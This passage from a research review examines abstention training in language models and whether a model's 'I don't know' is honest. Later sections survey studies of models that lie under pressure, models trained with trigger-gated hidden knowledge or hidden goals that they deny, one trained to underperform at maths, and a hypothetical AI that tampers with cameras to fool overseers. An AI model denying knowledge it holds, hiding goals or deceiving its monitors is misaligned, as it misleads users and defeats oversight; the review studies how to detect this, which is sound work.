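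The clearest evidence that fine-tuning changes knowledge comes from Gekhman and colleagues' experiments and from the fall in TriviaQA accuracy after fine-tuning on answers. The loss of abstention in *SEAT* may involve a change in representation, but a plot of the principal components can't establish that the signal is gone. On MMLU, a shift in the abstention threshold is a good explanation for both the difference between CRaFT and the simpler recipe and the loss of abstention after training on answers alone. It can't explain why both abstention recipes achieved a higher d′ than prompting. That requires a better readout, a sharper signal or a learned shortcut, such as relying on the subject of the question.

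## Behavioural tests of trained abstention

After abstention training, a model may abstain because it lacks the answer or because it is responding to a cue that often accompanies a missing answer, such as an obscure name, an unusual kind of question or an instruction in the prompt. Behavioural tests can distinguish some of these cases by varying one influence at a time. They can also reveal patterns that a change in the abstention threshold alone would not produce.

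### Errors that resemble recall

A model that gets a fact wrong may be guessing or may be misled by something it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) calls the first kind of error an unassociated hallucination and the second an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination occurs when a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", although it has learned nothing that links her to that city. If the model completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", the hallucination is associated, because training data that often mentions the two together has left a strong but misleading link in the model's parameters.

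To sort errors into these two kinds, they had base models complete sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they reran the sentence while blocking attention to the person's name, so that later tokens could not draw on what the model had retrieved about that person. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

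For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. The share was about 29% for the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in this model.

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
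| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Checking whether several sampled answers agree gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

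The sorting method accounts for part of the overlap, because it labels an error "associated" only if the error depends on the name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does. However, the activations at the name and at the last token also overlap, and the sorting method did not use them.

### Tuning on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues next fine-tuned the model to abstain on one kind of error at a time. The training data had 1,000 questions the model answered correctly, with its answers unchanged, and 1,000 questions it got wrong, with each answer replaced by one of ten stock abstentions. They tested the fine-tuned model on 200 questions of each kind.

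After the model was trained to abstain on unassociated errors, it abstained on 82% of new questions that had produced such errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for distinguishing unassociated errors from correct answers, and about zero for associated errors. Training made the model abstain more often on associated errors, but no more often than on questions it could answer.

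Training directly on associated errors worked poorly. The model abstained on only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors, and on 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated errors. This suggests that abstention training can only teach a model to use distinctions that its activations already contain. The probes found a clear difference between correct answers and unassociated errors, and the model learned to use it through training. They found little difference between correct answers and associated errors, and training on 1,000 associated errors did not create one.

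That conclusion applies to light training, in this case one pass through 2,000 examples with low-rank updates. Heavier training aimed at associated errors might do better, since Kapoor and colleagues got a better signal of correctness by fine-tuning a model to judge its own answers than by probing the original model.

The failed transfer is also evidence against a pure threshold change. Suppose the model had a single scale of doubt, with unassociated errors near the top and associated errors close to correct answers. Any threshold low enough to make the model abstain on a third of the associated errors would also make it abstain on nearly all the unassociated ones. The model instead abstained on fewer of the unassociated errors, so training on associated errors must have made abstention depend on something other than that scale.

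The model may have succeeded with unassociated errors by learning to decline questions about obscure people. A person's popularity alone separates these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. This would also explain why the model declined many questions it could answer. A better test would match the questions on popularity and check whether the model still abstains more often on those it would otherwise get wrong.

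Other training methods miss the same kind of error. Many of the confident errors that CRaFT drops from its training data and that Asaria and colleagues' method could not flag are probably associated errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy looks like another example.

### Abstaining when documents lack the answer

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests abstention on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Models receive passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. The 700 answerable questions are about facts in that version, and the 300 unanswerable ones are about features added later. For example, one unanswerable question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so they are closely related to the question but don't contain the answer.

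A response gets credit only if it acknowledges that the model lacks the information. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide no points. Thakur and colleagues count this as a premise denial, since the model can't have information about what the game's makers added later.

Trust-Align 3B and 7B are versions of Qwen2.5 trained with preference optimisation to answer only from retrieved documents. The next table compares them with the original models. The original models' abstention rates on answerable questions, and all values of d′ and the criterion, are calculated from the published figures.

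| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Accuracy when it answers | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 50.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 52.2% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 60.5% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 1.1 | −0.7 |

Thakur and colleagues plotted correct abstention against the share of answerable questions attempted, and found that the trained models lie on or near the frontier formed by 40 other model configurations. They conclude that training moves models along the existing trade-off without improving it. This is consistent with a threshold change but doesn't establish one, because the frontier joins the best results of different models and doesn't show what would happen if one model's threshold moved.

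A threshold change could explain the large fall in the criterion, but not the fall in d′. Part of the fall in d′ may come from assuming normal distributions with equal variance, which matters more when a rate is as low as 2%. Even so, there is no evidence in these figures that training helped the models recognise what they did not know.

If Trust-Align 3B declined questions when its doubt about its own answers passed a threshold, its accuracy on the questions it answered should also have risen a lot, because it answered fewer than half of the answerable ones. Its accuracy rose by only two points. The original model scored 43% on the questions that Trust-Align declined, which implies a score of about 57% on the questions that Trust-Align answered. Trust-Align was therefore slightly more likely to answer questions that the original model could answer correctly, but it did slightly worse on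 them than the original model would have.

Trust-Align 3B declined about 63% of the questions the original model got wrong and 50% of those it got right. R-Tuning-R was far more selective on ParaRel, probably because its training labels reflected what the model could answer, whereas Trust-Align's training depended on whether the documents contained the answer.

Trust-Align did not follow its own rule closely either. The retriever supplied the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so at least 84% of the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined must have come with their relevant passage.

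An instruction can have a similar effect to this training. In a related test, Thakur and colleagues told six untuned models, some in more than one configuration, to answer only from a single retrieved passage. The models declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33 to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt also allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5 to 19% of the answerable questions. The passage often lacked the answer, so the models were correctly following the instruction in many of the extra abstentions. Models trained with Trust-Align may have learned to behave as though their prompt always told them to answer only from the retrieved text.

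Changing the input can improve abstention more than training did. Across the 40 configurations, supplying documents raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and the share of answerable questions attempted from 90.6% to 97.3%. But irrelevant context can reduce correct abstention. Each question opens with a short scenario about a player, such as someone riding a horse across the plains. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenario from the question and the search query, correct abstention rose in all ten models tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average, and the models attempted almost as many answerable questions as before.

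Part of the difficulty is transferring a decision rule from one kind of question to another. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a probe to add abstention to a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. On a dataset not used in training, the probe's abstention score ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Performance dropped because of the answers and the rule that turned the score into a decision.

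### Removing the instruction

Trained abstention can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 10%.

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success on unanswerable maths problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. On trivia, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. In the other model, Xiaomi's MiMo 7B, wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, and accuracy began to climb only afterwards. We would expect this order if training changed the output policy quickly and knowledge slowly.

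In a separate test, half the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's success on these questions fell to zero.

A permanent change in the threshold would have raised abstention under both kinds of prompt. Instead, the model seems to have used whatever signal of unanswerability it had only when the prompt included the instruction. Wang and colleagues did not probe the model, so the signal itself could also depend on the instruction. Pramono and colleagues' experiments on videos make this less likely, since the direction for unanswerability in their Qwen model was nearly the same whether or not the prompt permitted abstention.

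The failure is surprising because half the training prompts also lacked the instruction. One possible reason is that the model never abstained without the instruction, so all its responses to an unanswerable question earned the same reward. Those prompts would then have taught it nothing about abstaining, while it was still rewarded for answering the answerable questions that lacked the instruction.

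Li and Gu's student model learned to abstain without being instructed to, including on subjects outside its training. It could learn from the teacher's probabilities even on questions where it would never have abstained by itself. This suggests that when a model needs an instruction to abstain, the reason is how it was trained rather than a general limit of abstention training.

Prompts can also distort comparisons between trained and untrained models. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a prompt that enables abstention for models trained with TruthRL, but a prompt that asks only for an answer for the versions it calls PreRL and AccRL. A difference in abstention between these groups would combine the effects of training and prompting.

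DeclineCraft separates the effect of training from the effect of the prompt for Abstain-R1, the 3-billion-parameter model from Liang and colleagues. Thakur and colleagues ran Abstain-R1 with the prompt template from its training, and ran the original Qwen2.5 model with both that template and their own prompt.

| Model and prompt | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | d′ | Criterion |
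| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Original model, Abstain-R1's template | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Abstain-R1, same template | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The template accounts for 40 of the 52 points by which correct abstention rose. Training added the other 12 and lost fewer than three points on answerable questions. This raised d′ from 1.4 to 1.8, which is more than sampling error would readily explain, so when the prompt stays the same, training did more than lower the threshold for abstaining. But compared with the original model under its ordinary prompt, the gain in d′ is too small to be sure of.

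Abstain-R1 improved on DeclineCraft, whose questions have answers that the model lacks, even though its reward never favoured abstaining on such questions. On an answerable question, Liang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", so even a wrong answer scored higher than abstaining. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. The reward therefore trained the model to detect faults in the question, and some of what it learned carried over to missing facts.

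### Choosing "Unknown" on solvable puzzles

A model may also abstain on questions it can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* calls this abstention inflation. The researchers gave three commercial models logic puzzles in which a set of facts makes a conclusion either true or false, then repeated the puzzles with "Unknown" as a third option.

Average accuracy fell from 79% to 59%, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the puzzles. When asked why, they nearly always responded that the puzzle's facts did not determine the answer. But when the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained, the models got 66% right.

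Guessing between true and false would give 50% accuracy. If a model knows the answer to a share k of these puzzles and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 66% implies that k is about 32%. This probably overstates how often the models knew the answer at first, because the follow-up showed them their earlier reasoning, told them to pay more attention and said that the question could be reasoned out.

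The original scores suggest a lower value of k. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points while abstention rose by 34.5 points, so about 57% of the abstentions replaced correct answers, if the other answers stayed the same. The same formula then gives a k of about 15%. Accuracy on the puzzles the models still answered rose from 79% to about 91%. Most of the abstentions were therefore on puzzles where the models had been doing little better than guessing.

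"Unknown" is the wrong answer to such a puzzle, but a model that gives it may really have failed to find a proof. In one example, adding "Unknown" as an option changed GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning as well as its answer. The model derived "Kendra is presidential" in five steps when it had to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "Unknown", it abandoned the derivation and stated that no fact established a step it needed.

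The models did not simply abstain whenever they were likely to be wrong. On LogiQA, a set of four-option reasoning questions, GPT-5.4 nano got only 51% right but chose an added "Unknown" option on just 5.6%. "Unknown" can be the correct answer to a logic puzzle, whereas a four-option exam question normally has an answer among its options. The models chose "Unknown" on 85% of the puzzles whose facts left the conclusion open, compared with 34.5% of the solvable ones. These rates give a d′ of 1.4 and a criterion of −0.3, so the models distinguished the two kinds of puzzle fairly well but leaned towards "Unknown".

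The researchers argue that models abstain because they are given an extra option, whatever it is called. When they replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Cerulean", abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. But they still asked in the instructions whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could infer the third word's purpose. One reply described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. These results also come from copies of the commercial models hosted by a partner company, and the researchers say those copies performed very differently from the public versions.

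### Whether later layers override a correct answer

The same study proposes that the models reach the right answer and that later layers then replace it with "Unknown". Its first evidence comes from a separate language model that read each chain of thought and judged which conclusion it supported. The share of chains from which this model could not recover the correct answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0% when "Unknown" became available, much less than accuracy fell.

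That average includes the many puzzles on which the models did not abstain. When they did abstain, 40.6% of the chains of thought supported the correct answer and 37.4% supported the opposite one, which is close to an even split. Some chains may contain a correct answer that the model then withheld, but these figures can't show that this was common.

The second piece of evidence is the logit-lens test on the three versions of Olmo 3. The researchers compared the log-probability of "Unknown" with that of the two definite verdicts combined, and measured how much adding "Unknown" as an option raised the difference at each of 33 layers. The final column below gives the last-layer gap in the score for "Unknown" between puzzles where the option made the model abstain and puzzles it got wrong even without the option.

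| Version of Olmo 3 | Average rise, layers 26–33 | Rise at layer 33 | Gap between abstentions and errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 13.9 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A rise of 11.7 multiplies the odds of "Unknown" by about 120,000, compared with about 220 for the base model's rise of 5.4. Supervised tuning made this version much more responsive to the extra option. But "Unknown" was not a permitted answer before the researchers added it, so its probability should rise wherever the model prepares its output, normally in the late layers. A logit-lens test with "Cerulean" as the extra option would show how much of the rise comes from merely listing another word.

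The small rise in the reinforcement-learning version may also be misleading, because the test required a one-word answer with no reasoning first. A model trained to reason before it answers might assign little probability to any of the three verdicts at that point, and the comparison would then be weak evidence of its usual behaviour.

The test also never measured whether the middle layers favoured the correct verdict. The researchers infer this from the late rise in "Unknown" and the models' later success without that option, and they suggest probing for the correct verdict directly. If a probe found the right answer on puzzles where the model abstained, "Unknown" would misreport what the model knows, which would make it a kind of lie.

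In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and mistaken abstention in the two smallest. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, it still raised accuracy, but the tuned and base versions abstained at similar rates. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones on questions that call for abstention. A larger model may therefore stop abstaining on puzzles it can solve and still answer questions it should decline.

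## Detecting statements a model knows to be false

"I don't know" is a claim about the model, and it is false if the model does know. Abstention training may therefore replace some confident guesses with false statements that are harder to notice. Whether a detector could catch those statements depends partly on whether the training changed the model's internal beliefs or only its output policy.

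Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a reply containing at least one statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may establish the fact, for example through a search result that the model then contradicts. The model may give one answer to a neutral question and another under pressure. Or the model may have done so well in training that it must have learned the fact. In the first case, anyone can find the falsehood by reading the transcript. A false "I don't know" about a remembered fact needs evidence of the second or third kind, because an honest abstention can use the same words.

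### What a model believes and what it says

The table sorts replies to a factual question, such as what field Lee DuBridge worked in.

| | Gives the right answer | Gives a wrong answer | Says "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes the right answer | Honest answer | Knowing falsehood | False "I don't know" (training may fill this cell) |
| Believes a wrong answer | Knowing falsehood that happens to be true | Sincere error, if it gives the answer it believes (training aims to empty this cell) | Hides a mistaken belief |
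| Has no belief | Lucky guess | Wrong guess (training aims to empty this cell) | Honest abstention |

Training methods such as R-Tuning-R treat all wrong answers alike, so they target sincere errors, which the model believes, as well as wrong guesses. Experiments by Cheang and colleagues suggest that these methods prevent few of the sincere errors.

Training can produce false abstentions in two ways. It may move the threshold for abstaining so far that the model declines questions it could answer, or it may use wrong labels. *Inside-Out* found facts that a model encodes but almost never produces. A training recipe that sorts questions by the model's answers would label these facts unknown and teach the model to deny knowing them.

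A model can sincerely say "I don't know" even when it knows the answer. If its knowledge signal for DuBridge is weak, but it would have said "physics" if forced to answer, then it is mistaken about its own knowledge rather than misreporting it.

### What each kind of change would mean for a detector

If abstention training changed only the output policy, a truth probe fitted before training should still work afterward. A probe for whether the model knows an answer should also still give high scores on questions the model can answer, even when it declines them. Detecting false abstentions is harder, because the detector has to pick out the questions the model can answer from among only those it declined.

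In the earlier worked example, with means of ±1, the probe's AUROC over all questions is 0.92. If the model abstains exactly when the signal is below 0, the AUROC among declined questions is 0.80. With the noisy readout, the model sometimes abstains despite a strong signal, and the AUROC among declined questions is 0.91. So a probe on the same signal becomes less useful as training ties abstention more closely to that signal, because more of the remaining false abstentions are sincere.

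*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tested models that hide what they know, using a frozen direction that separates the activations of right options from those of wrong ones. The method adapts a forensic technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for a stronger response to it. Dingeto projected the activations at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question onto this direction. The score is the highest projection minus the projection of the option the model chose, so a large score suggests that the model recognises one option but outputs another.

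Dingeto fitted the direction on Google's Gemma 2 9B, then applied it to a copy trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. The score separated answers the model was hiding from answers it did not know with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that used only the text. On two models that other researchers had built to hide knowledge, the AUROC was 0.89 and 0.85. The signal survived training that changed what the model said, but not unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge, or training designed to defeat the method.

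These models gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, so there was always a chosen option to compare. For open questions, Dingeto used the highest projection alone and got an AUROC of 0.78 on trivia. That method could in principle also test an "I don't know" response.

If abstention training moved the representation, a frozen probe could fail unnoticed, because it would still return a score for every reply. Researchers would have to refit the probe on the trained model and test it on abstentions whose truth they had established separately, for instance by making the model answer. Even if the representation has not moved, a probe for plain facts may miss other kinds of falsehood, as Ying and colleagues found with sycophantic lies.

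### Traces left by fine-tuning

Refitting a probe can also give misleadingly good results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two copies almost perfectly, and AUROC rose by 0.16 to 0.28 over the untuned models. This rise does not necessarily show that training on wrong answers sharpened a representation of dishonesty.

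A control experiment makes this doubtful. Two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty were just as easy to tell apart, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. A probe that compares two separately trained copies can therefore succeed by detecting which copy produced the activations. The direction that separates the two control copies was nearly at right angles to the supposed honesty direction, so this effect may not explain the whole gain. That is weak evidence, however, because most pairs of directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles.

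The honesty direction also depended heavily on wording. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the researcher paraphrased the questions. The copies in that test may have been trained with slightly different settings, so the size of the fall is less certain.

The study does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones. If they didn't, they did not know their answers were false. To study abstention, researchers should compare false and honest abstentions within a single trained model and test the probe on reworded questions.

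### Preference training and indifference to the truth

Preference training can make what a model says depend less on its evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant whose user wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the feature out. The paper compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at user satisfaction. The table gives the claims of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after this training.

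| Assistant's information | Claims the feature is present | Says it is unknown | Claims it is absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The association between the information and the claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, as measured by Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1 for categorical data.

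This is close to the reverse of abstention training. Averaged over the two conditions in which the information was available, the rates of saying "unknown" imply that the criterion rose from 0.3 to 1.5 and d′ fell from 1.25 to 0.5. The model became much less likely to say "unknown", and its remaining "unknown" answers tracked the evidence less well, which a threshold change can't explain.

To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers asked about the feature in multiple-choice form and used the probability of the first token. These beliefs changed less than the claims did. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Their Bullshit Index expresses this as

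1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and its claim that it is. The index rose by 0.285 after training. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would have an index near 0, like an honest one, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

But multiple-choice answers are also outputs. The training rewarded conversational replies, so it may have left multiple-choice answers largely unchanged, whatever happened inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) notes that preference training acts on answers without directly supervising internal states. It reports that, on a logic task, a probe separated valid from altered conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for logical structures missing from the probe's training data. This is more direct evidence that a model can compute something its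 answers don't reflect, but it doesn't show that preference training caused the gap.

### Tests that compare beliefs with statements

Honesty tests need to distinguish a lie from a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* does this by asking about the same fact under different conditions. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a misleading press statement. Neutral prompts ask for the fact directly three times, with two more indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A language model converts each reply into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. A reply given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

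The models of early 2025 lied on between 27% of the examples, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 63%, for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth, its answer matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

MASK's honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie. Evasion doesn't count as lying, so a false "I don't know" doesn't lower the score. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 examples, and abstention training turns half of those lies into "I don't know". Its score rises from 60% to 80%, although it tells the truth no more often. If the model also answers "I don't know" to the neutral questions, the benchmark records no belief and therefore can't record a lie. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a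 developer's safety assessment, uses a normalised score that counts only cases in which the test can identify the model's knowledge. This excludes examples with no recorded belief, but it still doesn't count a false "I don't know" as a lie.

A later paper, *Just Ask Jev* (2026), improves the comparison by giving a judge model the five replies to neutral questions along with the statement made under pressure, and letting the judge infer what the model believes. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of lies it catches with the share of its flags that are right, was 0.98 on factual items from MASK. The paper's reconstruction of MASK's own procedure scored 0.78 because errors accumulated over its steps. These tests used replies from one small model, Gemma 2 2B. On one part of the benchmark, most of the judge's false alarms came from cases where the model continued a user's draft containing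 a false claim, and it is debatable whether that counts as asserting the claim.

Activation steering offers some evidence that such lies come from the output policy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised the MASK honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Steering doesn't supply the relevant facts, so the model presumably had them already.

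### Probes on false denials

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on true and false denials with identical wording. They used part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer. These denials are safety refusals phrased as abstentions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, 78 false denials and 112 honest ones read exactly "I do not know the answer."

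The researchers built a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denials after every question and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The table compares this direction with the 97.5th percentile of 1,000 random directions.

| Model | AUROC, knowledge direction | AUROC, random directions (97.5th percentile) |
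| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The random directions probably did so well because the false and honest denials followed different questions, so any difference between the questions can help tell the two kinds of denial apart. This could also explain part of the knowledge direction's success. The Gemma result is based on only 34 false denials.

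A detector can look much better than it is unless the honest and false replies it is tested on have identical wording. Another direction in the study came from role-play by characters who deny knowing things. It flagged 88% of the false denials on Llama, but also 95% of the honest ones, so it was mostly detecting denial. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest replies, none of the study's detectors caught half of the benchmark's lies on any model.

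Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and more training data, about 153,000 transcripts. Most of these transcripts contain no lie that depends on the particular model's private beliefs. They tested the probes on eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained to have a hidden goal or belief and deny it. After each denial, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probes' scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

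The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that deny knowing the user's gender, which are the closest cases to a false "I don't know".

The two gender models came from *Did you lie?*, which looked for evidence that they held the belief they denied. One told the user it had no information about their gender, but used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French. In that study, three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that lied because of a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie.

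The newer probes are probably a real improvement, but Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only those lies that a monitor had detected in the model's chain of thought, which may have removed difficult cases. The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" also did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. In these models, asking a follow-up question may recover most of the information that the probe does.

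Another result suggests that a model's beliefs can depend on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny having this goal. The model did not pursue the goal with free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest replies, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. A model trained to abstain in certain settings might also have a weaker knowledge signal in those settings, and a probe fitted in other settings would miss it.

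Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole models to act as lie detectors and found that they barely outperformed prompted models on lies unlike those in their training data. A detector's accuracy on other lies is therefore weak evidence that it will recognise false abstentions.

### How often a flag would be right

False abstentions may be rare, and if they are, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the abstentions it flags. Suppose a model abstains 10,000 times and 2% of those abstentions are false. A probe that catches 90% of the false abstentions flags 180 of the 200. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest abstentions, that adds 490 false alarms. Only 180 of the 670 flagged abstentions, or 27%, are then false.

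Catching 90% with 5% false alarms is also optimistic. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this requires an AUROC of 0.98. A probe with an AUROC of 0.79, like the one for identical denials on Llama, would catch only about 31% at the same false-alarm rate.

| Share of abstentions that are false | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
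| 2% | 31% | 5% | 11% |
| 12% | 90% | 5% | 71% |
| 12% | 31% | 5% | 46% |

The last two rows use 12% because the untuned model had correctly answered roughly that share of the ParaRel questions that R-Tuning-R declined, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A detector is therefore more useful on a badly over-cautious model than on a well-trained one. When false abstentions are rare, its flags are better used to choose questions for a second check than as evidence that the model is concealing something.

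### Errors the model believes

A lie detector looks for conflict between a model's beliefs and its output, and a sincere error involves no such conflict. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs. Associated hallucinations are especially hard to detect because their activations are similar to those of correct recall.

Abstention training can make associated errors a larger share of the errors that remain. In Cheang and colleagues' Llama 3 model, 16% of the original errors were associated. The trained model abstained on 82% of unassociated errors and 28% of associated ones. If those rates held for the whole set and the model repeated its other errors, the associated share would rise to about 43%. Finding the associated errors would require checking the answers against an outside source.

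## Eliciting knowledge a model does not report

A detector that flags a false "I don't know" still leaves the user without an answer. Researchers call the problem of getting the answer out of the model "eliciting latent knowledge". In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

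A predictor in the system takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor would need to represent the tampering internally, but people would see only a video of a safe diamond.

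One remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't follow. Two kinds of reporter would answer the simple cases correctly. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's internal state into terms that people use. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

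If people judge every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, so training does not favour either. If people make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets the lower loss. In the most important case, where people can't detect the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

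Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they look for a plausible counterexample to each proposal. One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator seems not to need that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that is a counterexample. This reporter uses the state only as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers change with the state but reveal nothing about it.

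### Two rules for saying "I don't know"

Abstention training has a milder form of this ambiguity. Methods such as R-Tuning-R label each question by whether the model's answer matched one that people consider correct. A model could fit those labels by abstaining when its recall fails or when a question looks hard to people.

Suppose every training question is about either a famous person or an obscure one, and the model always gets the famous ones right and the obscure ones wrong. Both rules fit every label. A user asks for the three-letter code of Ouagadougou's airport, which few people know but the model has seen many times. The user also asks who won last night's football final. Many people know the answer, but the match took place after the model's training.

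| Rule the model learned | Airport code | Last night's final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain when recall fails | Gives the code | "I don't know" |
| Abstain when the question looks hard to people | "I don't know" | Guesses |

Under the difficulty rule, the model falsely denies knowing the airport code, and its perfect score in training gave no warning of this.

The ambiguity is milder than in the vault example because the labels depend on the model's own failures. If the training data included airport codes that the model could recall, the labels for those questions would be to answer, and the difficulty rule would have a higher loss. Real datasets contain many such questions. Still, difficulty can be a good approximation, as popularity was for Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors.

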